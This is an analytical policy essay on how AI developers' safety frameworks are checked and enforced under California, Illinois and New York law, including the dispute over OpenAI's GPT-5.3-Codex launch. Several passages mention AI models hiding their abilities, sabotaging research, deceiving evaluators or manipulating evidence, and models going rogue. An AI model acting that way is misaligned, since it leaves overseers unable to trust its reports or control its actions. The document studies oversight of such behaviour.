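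Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied state programmes of this type more rigorously. She used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which companies must report their releases, and found that manufacturing plants required to plan cut the total weight of chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted their programmes and also found strong evidence of an effect. Both studies rely on what companies report. The second paper's working version cautions that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

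This evidence applies only partly to AI. It shows that compulsory planning can change what companies do, even when they have no duty to follow the plan. But a factory often saves money by using less solvent, while an AI company usually loses money by delaying a model. The effect on AI companies would also be harder to measure, because researchers can track a factory's chemical releases each year but can't count catastrophes that did not happen. They would also struggle to find a comparison group, since there are so few frontier developers and nearly all of them sell in California.

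Food safety is a closer parallel in one respect, because contamination is hard to see and companies do have to follow their safety plans. Under the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points system, a food company identifies the points where contamination could occur, sets a limit for each, monitors them and keeps records. After American meat plants adopted the system in the late 1990s, the USDA found that *Salmonella* had fallen by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illness from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer stress that these before-and-after figures do not rule out other causes.

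The plans were often poor. The USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations at 44. In 42 of those cases, the company had not fully analysed its hazards. Every plant had inspectors, but they lacked the expertise to judge a plan's design and could check only whether workers followed it. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans. The USDA had this much trouble even with staff in every plant. California has no AI inspectors, so it can hardly assume that developers' frameworks are sound just because they exist.

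BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico shows that even official approval can be weak evidence that a plan is sound. The federal regulator had approved the plan before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010. According to the national commission that investigated the disaster, BP had listed walruses among the animals at risk, though none live in the Gulf, and had named a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier. BP also claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, but they could not keep up with the well, which released roughly 60,000 a day at its peak.

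An approving official could have caught the mistaken reference to walruses in BP's oil spill response plan by reading it. The plan's claim about capacity was more dangerous, and only a realistic drill or an independent calculation would have exposed it. SB 53 requires AI companies to describe how they would respond to a critical safety incident, but not to rehearse the response. The comparison is limited because BP's plan dealt mainly with cleaning up after an accident, while AI frameworks are largely about preventing one.

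### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* made a different case for compulsory disclosure, without arguing for or against any bill. It observed that AI companies had not settled on norms for transparency and that the science of testing models was immature, so legislators lacked the facts they needed to write good detailed rules. It therefore recommended policies that generate evidence. In this approach, which it called "trust but verify", companies would publish information under clear standards, and independent checks, whistleblowers and reports of adverse events would show whether that information was accurate.

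Singer and colleagues apply the argument to SB 53. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may expose the public to serious harm. Compulsory disclosure lets legislators learn in the meantime. Some of these writers have ties to what they assess. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write the 2026 one, now works at Anthropic, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives incident reports.

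In *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism*, Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen propose a "rolling-rule regime" for the environment. Local bodies set their own targets and report in detail on their results, and regulators use the reports to revise the minimum standards for everyone. California has created the reports, but no agency has the job of turning what companies disclose into a minimum level of safety, so the legislature would have to do that itself. The state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the Act's definitions each year.

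California turned the leading companies' voluntary practice into a legal requirement through SB 53's framework duty. The Act adds a steadier supply of evidence, including reports of incidents that companies might have preferred to keep quiet. Verification is less developed, and Singer and colleagues write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

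### Five claimed improvements

Supporters of compliance frameworks expect them to improve on voluntary policies in several specific ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

A company can change a voluntary policy without announcing it, a practice that *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and explain any material change, though the developer makes the first judgement about which changes are material. The European code is stricter, requiring signatories to record every update in a changelog with a version number, the date and the reasons. The most prominent retreat so far is poor evidence that companies need the Californian rule, because Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause. The case for the rule therefore rests mostly on what its text requires, not on past behaviour.

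**False statements.** Compulsory reports seem to be more reliable than voluntary ones, at least in environmental policy. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite research that found a strategic bias in the greenhouse gas cuts that American companies voluntarily reported to the government, some of which may have been "no more than greenwash", so their own study used compulsory reports of toxic emissions. SB 53 requires reports and also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic has asked Congress to explicitly prohibit laboratories from lying about compliance with their frameworks, which suggests that at least one company would accept such a rule. But a ban on lying deters only those who think they might be caught, and outsiders can rarely see what happens inside a laboratory.

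A common list of topics makes companies' frameworks easier to compare and their omissions easier to spot. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' frameworks with the European code and found that Anthropic and OpenAI both provided for independent checks of their security, while Google DeepMind mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard, and Meta and xAI did not mention it. Anyone can make a similar comparison using SB 53's ten topics.

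Before SB 53, companies differed considerably in how much they disclosed about safety testing. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, includes the case of Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral model in 2023 with benchmark scores but few details of safety testing. The dataset wrongly labels this a violation of SB 53. The release came two years before the Act, and the passage the dataset relies on is a legislative finding that imposes no duty. The case still illustrates the inconsistency that legislators complained about.

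Comparing the companies' actual standards is much harder. USDA inspectors did not consistently record repeat violations at food plants. Coglianese and Lazer think this was partly because each plant had its own plan, so every violation had to be judged in context. Two AI companies that set different thresholds and run different tests would be hard to compare for the same reason. But requiring a single format risks encouraging companies to copy generic plans that don't fit their own circumstances. Several other oil companies had spill plans almost identical to BP's for the Gulf of Mexico, and some of them also mentioned walruses, which don't live there.

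A compliance framework can protect employees who report violations, and employees can uncover things that an official would miss. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a medical director at a drug company who suspected a scientist of running 10 trials and inventing the results of another 90. Without alerting the scientist, he could check how many animals had left the store and how much of the drug had been used. One critic warned that unless the law protected whistleblowers, food companies had little reason not to falsify their safety records.

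The law also appears to fill a gap in AI. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found internal reporting channels at Anthropic and OpenAI, and protection against retaliation at Anthropic, but no reference to either in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta. Those two may have had suitable policies elsewhere, but staff now have statutory rights that do not depend on the company's goodwill. This claim has perhaps the strongest support of the five, although SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee weakens it. The Act also only permits staff to speak, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite would require the head of compliance to report any manager who ignored a warning.

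Companies cannot opt out of SB 53, as they could with the commitments made in Seoul or at the White House. When the Institute compared frameworks, xAI had not identified any internal body to oversee its risk management. SB 53 now requires large developers to describe their internal governance, so omitting that description would be an obvious breach.

The Act does not necessarily cover the more reluctant companies. Apple, which scored 13% on the White House commitments, falls under SB 53 only if it trains a model above the computing threshold. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, but it too would need to have trained such a model, and California would then have to enforce a judgment against a company based in China. The Act most clearly covers developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were already among the best at keeping their voluntary commitments.

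## Who checks whether a company follows its framework?

No public body in California has the job of checking whether a company follows its framework. SB 53 does not provide for inspections or audits, so a breach will usually come to light only if the company discloses it, an employee reports it or an incident exposes it. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one.

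An outsider could check whether a company did what its framework promises, whether the framework is adequate, or whether a particular model is safe. Records and interviews can often settle the first question. Deciding whether a framework is adequate requires a judgement about risk, and deciding whether a model is safe depends on testing the model itself.

Suppose Harrow, the imaginary company with the precise framework, had promised filters that block 80% of a fixed set of harmful biology requests instead of 99%, and the filters on its new model block 85%. An auditor who repeats the test would correctly report that Harrow kept its promise. But if rephrased requests also get through 15% of the time, a persistent user would need only about seven attempts, on average, to get a harmful answer. Most biosecurity experts would probably judge the framework inadequate, even though Harrow complied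 with it.

Harrow's model could still be safe if its abilities in biology are too limited for its answers to be useful. Conversely, a company could follow a demanding framework exactly and still release a dangerous model because nobody had thought to test for the dangerous ability.

### Boards, compliance staff and whistleblowers

A company's own people have the best information and sometimes the power to act on it. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, which none of the state offices can do on its own authority. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports. SB 53 lets each company decide how many compliance staff to have and does not require those staff to be independent of the executives who want to release a model.

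Internal records may improve. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system as one of its measures for models that can automate AI research. The system would collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. A compliance officer with these logs could check most promises directly instead of relying on colleagues' memories.

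Anthropic also warns that, by that stage, AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be good at deceiving people or obscuring evidence. It recommends that analysts then consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. An outside auditor who relied on the same logs would face the same risk.

Employees may notice a breach that compliance staff missed or ignored, but they cannot demand documents. The whistleblower provisions mainly protect employees who work on critical safety incidents.

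### What the state offices can see

Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services their own incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The summaries give officials a company's conclusions without most of the evidence, and the office cannot use SB 53 to demand the underlying tests. The Attorney General can subpoena the tests but first needs a reason to investigate.

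The office has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* while at the University of Oxford. Singer and colleagues say the choices California faces at the start of implementation include how to triage information about incidents and how detailed frameworks should be. A handful of experts could read every framework and incident report, but testing the models would take many more, along with computing power and model access that SB 53 does not give the office.

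New York's office will receive similar reports from January 2027, and it could use its rule-making power to demand the frameworks themselves.

Large developers will pay for the offices in both New York and Illinois. Under the Illinois act, each owes a share of the cost of administering the law, plus any deficit from earlier years. If five companies split a $5 million annual cost equally, each would pay $1 million, at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it. Hiring is therefore a bigger obstacle than money to a competent office in either state, because the offices need people whom the laboratories also want. The Illinois legislature set no staffing target.

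The Illinois agency must work with the state's Attorney General to review developers' incident reports. From 2029 it must also send the legislature a yearly report, which can recommend changes to the Act. The agency will be the only one of the three state offices to receive regular audit reports.

### How the Illinois audit works

A large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The table compares this duty with California's two new laws.

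| | Illinois audit duty | California's SB 813 | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a frontier developer have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Key date | 1 January 2028 | Criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | Only registered auditors may work from 1 January 2029 |
| Who accredits auditors | Nobody; the company chooses one that meets the Act's conditions | The Government Operations Agency designates those with proven expertise | The same agency registers them but does not endorse them |
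| What they examine | Compliance with the framework and transparency duties, and internal controls | The risks of an AI system or model | Controls, processes and systems needed to comply with state law |
| Who pays | The company | The company may pay market rates | The company may pay reasonable compensation |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The criteria for auditors | The register of auditors |
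| Does passing give a safe harbour? | No | No, but some audits count as evidence in lawsuits | No |

The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements to the company's compliance processes. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff enough power to carry out its framework.

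Under the enacted text, the audit covers only Section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and honest statements. Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly, as covering the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor could find substantial compliance at a company that illegally concealed an incident, unless the company had also broken a promise in its framework about how it handles incidents.

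The audit mostly checks whether the company keeps its promises. Section 10, like SB 53, does not require a company's danger thresholds to be sensible. If Linden, the imaginary company with the vague framework, did consider the safety evidence before each release, an auditor could sign a favourable report even if they thought the release reckless. The auditor may add this criticism, but the Act doesn't require it. The assessment of internal controls comes closest to checking adequacy, because a safety officer whom executives can ignore is a weakness regardless of the framework's commitments.

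Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the company may make them read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask to see the report itself, the company may still make the redactions the Act permits. State officials could therefore know little more than the public about a serious finding that the company classed as a trade secret, at least until the Attorney General opened an investigation. The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

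A company that passes an audit can still be sued. Failing an audit is not itself a violation, but the Attorney General could use a list of material deviations to find breaches of the framework, each of which can lead to a penalty. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, so they can fix problems early. It seems the Act would not require them to publish the results.

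### California regulates the auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" and the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation. However, a WilmerHale summary on Mondaq counts California as the third state to recognise AI auditing in this way, after Connecticut and Virginia.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a category of "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency, which oversees state administration, must decide how auditors apply for this status, what qualifies them and when they lose it. Applicants must disclose the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency can remove an organisation for conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity, among other reasons.

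These organisations would assess the risks posed by AI systems, which comes closer to judging adequacy and safety than the Illinois audit does. But no developer has to hire one. Each organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, and the Act does not require it to publish its findings about any company.

SB 813 is also unclear about what a verification organisation does. It defines every such organisation as an "AI auditor", someone who audits companies' compliance on behalf of others, but under a later clause an organisation can register without conducting compliance audits. The agency will probably have to resolve this when it writes its criteria.

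A company gains only a little legal protection from an audit under SB 813. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The provision may not apply when the Attorney General sues a company for breaking its framework, because the Attorney General need not allege that a model caused harm. Under an early version of the bill, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed that presumption, so descriptions of SB 813 as a safe harbour are out of date.

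AB 1405, which became law on the same day, regulates the conduct of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law must first register with the Government Operations Agency. An auditor must disclose the standards it uses and keep its evidence for ten years. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the matters under audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the final text.

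An auditor's report under AB 1405 must state whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate, and disclose gaps in the auditor's access. The report goes to the company, which does not have to publish it. Members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency may investigate and remove the auditor from the register. The law also protects an auditor's employees who report violations.

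Because SB 53 requires no audit, AB 1405 may at first matter more to other AI businesses than to frontier developers. AB 1405 could still affect the Illinois audits, because OpenAI and Anthropic will probably use many of the same controls to comply with both states' laws, and an auditor who examines those controls in California might need to register there. An exception covers audits required by statutes that become operative before AB 1405's "effective dates". The Illinois duty begins a year before California's registration rule, so the exception may apply, but the wording is ambiguous.

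### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

An evaluator embedded in a company could catch violations sooner than a yearly auditor. The auditor may learn in December that the company skipped a test in February, and by then the company may have replaced the model. An embedded evaluator could notice the skipped test before the model's release, and could also watch how staff use unreleased models, which outsiders otherwise know little about. But evaluators who depend on a company for daily access may come to share its assumptions or hesitate to offend it.

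The two announcements do not show that any evaluator has started work. The clearest later step was another promise, the voluntary White House accord, which both companies signed on 29 September and which provides for an external auditor. To judge the September pledges, outsiders would need to know who selects the evaluators, what they can see, whether they can publish without the company's consent, and what happens if they object to a release. The pledges are also voluntary, though either company could make its own binding by writing it into its compliance framework.

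### Objections to audits, and possible remedies

Companies will choose and pay their auditors. Illinois forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other and forbids fees that depend on the result, and California's SB 813 applies a similar rule on fees to its verification organisations. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but a company can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The Illinois legislature could go further by having the agency assign auditors and pay them from the levy it already collects from developers. Neither state has adopted such a system.

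California's legislators also relaxed a safeguard in AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so a lead auditor could sign a favourable report and begin negotiating for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

One reason to avoid very strict rules on auditors' employment is that few people understand both auditing and frontier models, and many of them have worked or will want to work at a laboratory. Illinois tries to widen the pool by requiring auditors to have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring them. California treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting AB 1405's independence rules. Accountants would bring experience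 in testing controls and resisting pressure from clients, but they would still depend on specialists to judge whether a biology test was any good.

Registration fees could keep out some well-qualified auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a 2025 estimate by the Government Operations Agency that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law lets the agency set fees up to its reasonable costs. If the estimate still holds and only 20 auditors split the full cost equally, each would owe $250,000 to $500,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small research group with more relevant expertise might not.

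The lack of an agreed standard is a more serious problem. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without them would create distrust. At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to the financial audits that businesses rely on. But financial auditors can test a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, so the comparison also supports the Chamber's argument. Anthropic, which supports outside review, concedes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that developers may differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment.

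SB 813 offers a way to develop standards. The Government Operations Agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But the criteria for auditors are not due until 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audits begin, so the first Illinois auditors may have to rely largely on general auditing standards.

Without any theory of AI risk, an auditor can check whether Harrow gave an outside laboratory the three weeks it promised, but deciding whether three weeks is long enough requires some agreed view of good practice. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of SB 813 distinguished audits of legal compliance from assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final law omits these assessments, and its definition of an audit covers only compliance.

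Auditors may also see too little. Illinois improves on voluntary review by giving them a legal right to the materials they need, but an auditor who must read thousands of pages on site without taking notes could easily miss an inconsistency. AB 1405 helps by requiring disclosure of gaps in access, so a company that withholds evidence risks having the omission recorded in the report. This requirement would be more useful if the public could read the report. The Illinois Act does require publication, and its auditors must describe their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, so readers should at least be able to tell whether an auditor examined test logs or mainly interviewed managers.

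## Can a company be penalised for breaking its own framework?

Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time a large frontier developer breaks its own framework. The first public accusation came in February 2026, within six weeks of the Act taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, claimed that OpenAI had launched a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law.

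### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For models at that level, a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment." These safeguards are meant to catch a model that works against its developer, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research.

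The disputed entry concerns models that OpenAI runs internally, and the Midas Project's complaint was about protection against the model itself. For public release, the same table requires protection against misuse by customers, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes at length. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and restricted risky accounts.

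OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

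Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed, according to Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication. Encode and the Midas Project both supported SB 53 in the legislature, so neither is neutral. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a separate summary, also interprets High cyber capability as triggering misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but qualifies this with "probably".

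The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has not publicly announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena, and sued the company in November, but all three actions concerned the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that, after the break-in, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for internal use.

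### What the state would have to prove

The Attorney General would first have to identify which document counts as OpenAI's framework under the Act. SB 53 has required a published framework since 1 January 2026, but OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until 28 May, so the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate in February. In the replies Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed the Midas Project's reading of that document but did not deny that the Act covered it. To deny that, OpenAI would have had to point to another published framework or admit that it had none.

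The answer is less clear for a model released after May. OpenAI could argue that only the newer document's promises bind it. But that document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for detail on deployment decisions, and the state could argue that this makes the appendix part of the legal framework. Adopting the newer document should not excuse an earlier breach, since a court would presumably judge a February release by the text in force in February.

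Next, the state would have to establish what the framework required. OpenAI's best argument rests on the neighbouring column of the table, which describes the risk that each safeguard addresses. There, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass its controls could undermine the company's management of all other risks "[i]n conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". On this reading, a model without long-range autonomy does not pose the risk and does not need the safeguard.

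The framework's text better supports The Midas Project's reading. The safeguards column includes conditions such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment", but not autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any category. If the cyber entry also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that passage.

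OpenAI could also point out that it rated the model High only as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. A court might hesitate to penalise a company for being cautious, because other companies could respond by rating their models lower. However, OpenAI described the safeguards associated with the High level in the system card as "a necessary precaution", which would make this defence hard to argue.

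The state would then have to show that OpenAI did not do what it promised. OpenAI had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but asynchronously, so it did not block harmful actions as they happened. It conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which it explains why its protections are sufficient. If the promise applied, this concession comes close to admitting a breach. The state would still need evidence that internal use was "large-scale", which it could seek by subpoenaing usage records.

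Even on OpenAI's own reading, the state might have a case. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction. The system card contains evidence on both sides:

- In simulated networks, OpenAI found that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, observed the model making new findings after tens of hours of analysis.
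- Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them.

OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated the model as lacking autonomy because the substitute tests had not demonstrated any.

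The Act's good-faith exception protects only statements, so it would not defeat a claim that OpenAI broke its framework. A court might still set a lower penalty if OpenAI made an honest mistake about what the framework required, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

The exception would matter if the state also alleged that OpenAI had misled the public. OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was treating the model as High, "activating the associated safeguards". A reader who stopped there would assume that every safeguard was in place. OpenAI would reply that it disclosed its narrower reading later in the same document.

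The timing makes that reading look less reasonable. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card of November 2025, OpenAI already expected models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". By December it was planning as though each new model could do so, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It therefore had about two months before the launch to correct any ambiguity in the table. This suggests carelessness more than bad faith, but the exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as honest.

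### Who decides what an ambiguous promise means?

The company is the first to decide whether it has followed its own framework. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group helped judge that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and nobody outside the company had to agree before the launch. Model Republic objects that no independent body can resolve disputes over such judgments before a model ships. SB 53 does not let the Attorney General issue binding interpretations of a company's framework, and it gives companies no procedure for requesting one. He can only decide whether to sue over a breach, and if he does, a court decides what the framework means.

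Bonta's office has prepared for this kind of work. In late 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). These specialists could help lawyers understand a test of autonomy but could not settle a dispute about wording.

A judge would have few precedents to follow. In contract cases, courts sometimes resolve an ambiguity against the party that wrote the text. That approach would favour the state, since OpenAI alone wrote the framework, and it would give other companies a reason to write clearly. But a framework isn't a contract, and courts are reluctant to punish someone for breaking a rule with no clear meaning. OpenAI could invoke that principle, although it usually protects people from unclear rules that somebody else wrote.

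A framework's published wording should carry more weight than what the company privately meant by it. SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks so that outsiders know what to expect, and outsiders cannot know about an intention the text does not state. If a company could defeat any accusation by explaining afterwards what it had meant, the duty to comply would have little force.

The state could also treat OpenAI's note as a change to the framework rather than a clarification. OpenAI would then have had 30 days to publish the modified framework with a justification. In February it only put a note in the system card and promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before releasing the model. The Act does not clearly require this, because it allows 30 days to publish a change.

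### How much would a breach cost?

OpenAI put its annualised revenue for 2025 at about $20 billion, or roughly $38,000 a minute. At that rate, about 26 minutes of revenue would cover the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. An EU fine of 3% of that annual revenue would be $600 million.

These figures only illustrate the scale of the penalties. The EU does not fine a company simply for breaking its own framework, and courts and regulators can set penalties well below the maximum.

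The total penalty in California would depend on how a court counted violations, because SB 53 sets a limit "per violation" without defining what counts as one violation. The table assumes, for illustration, that all the possible allegations about GPT-5.3-Codex are true.

| How a court might count | Maximum | Time to earn it at $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| The launch is one violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
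| Missing safeguards, a missing report, a misleading system card and a misleading press statement are four violations | $4 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Each day from 5 February until OpenAI published its new framework on 28 May is a violation | $112 million | 2 days |
| For comparison, an EU fine of 3% of revenue | $600 million | 11 days |

Counting four separate violations is plausible, though OpenAI would object that the missing safeguards and the missing report are a single failure. The case for counting each day as a violation is much weaker. California's SB 53 contains no daily penalty, whereas New York's legislature expressly set a daily charge for companies that fail to file disclosure statements. Nolan writes that the penalty could depend on a violation's duration as well as its severity. The Act mentions only severity, so a long breach might justify a larger penalty for each violation,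 but not one above $1 million.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing used to train a model. A developer whose model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety could have owed up to 10% of that cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones. If the computing cost $500 million, the first penalty could have reached $50 million. The Codex allegations might not have led to a penalty under that formula, because nobody has shown that the model caused harm of this kind.

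The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that industry groups thought even SB 53's lower penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The groups asked legislators for a "right to cure", which would give a company at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The legislature did not include one. Such a right might have let OpenAI avoid a penalty by rewriting the disputed entry within two months of a complaint, without adding any safeguards.

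### Does liability reward vague promises?

The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had written down a fairly specific requirement. If OpenAI had promised only to apply safeguards in proportion to the risk, as the imaginary company Linden did, critics would have had little to quote. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise other companies to keep their commitments as general as Linden's.

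In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that, according to Model Republic, barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. The Future of Life Institute thinks xAI never tied its limits to release decisions. If so, xAI had a better defence than the one it gave. Outsiders could question the release only because xAI had published a numerical limit.

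Vague wording has drawbacks for a company too. OpenAI's trouble came partly from failing to state an exception clearly. It would have had a much stronger defence if its framework had required misalignment safeguards only above a given score on a named test of autonomy. The safest framework for a company therefore makes precise promises that the company can easily keep and prove it kept, and SB 53 does not prevent a company from writing one.

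Liability can also influence how a company judges its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, said the old version put "enormous" pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, Model Republic reports. He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. That policy was voluntary, so the pressure came from the commercial cost of slowing down, and a legal penalty could add to it. OpenAI faced a similar temptation in February because, on its reading, a finding of long-range autonomy would have required safeguards it did not yet have.

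SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover ten topics, so the company cannot omit its thresholds or its approach to internal use. The requirement does less to prevent vagueness, because the Act only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic.

The rule on publishing changes gives better protection once a company has made a specific promise. If OpenAI had deleted the disputed entry, it would have had to justify the deletion publicly, and customers and legislators could have judged its reasons. The rule doesn't help if a framework was vague from the start. It may even discourage specific promises, since a company would have to explain removing them.

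Audits like those in Illinois could reveal breaches that outsiders cannot see, but they would not make a weak framework stricter. Model Republic argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework because the company designed it to be "easy to pass", though this is a critic's inference about the company's motive.

Requiring frameworks to have minimum content would address the incentive more directly. Model Republic compares frontier AI with accounting, where a private nonprofit writes the American standards under a federal regulator's supervision, so companies do not write the rules that auditors check them against. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a related system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods for achieving them.

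Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has said that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because he thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. This is a good reason not to write a biology test or a cyber benchmark into a statute, but a legislature could still require every threshold to name a test, the result that triggers action and the person who decides in cases of doubt. Companies would still choose the tests and the results. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain in advance how it would recognise long-range autonomy.

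### When a voluntary policy is misleading

Moving a promise from a compliance framework to a voluntary policy removes the penalty for breaking it, but not all legal risk. California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state is using in its November suit against OpenAI, covers misleading statements even in documents that no statute required the company to publish.

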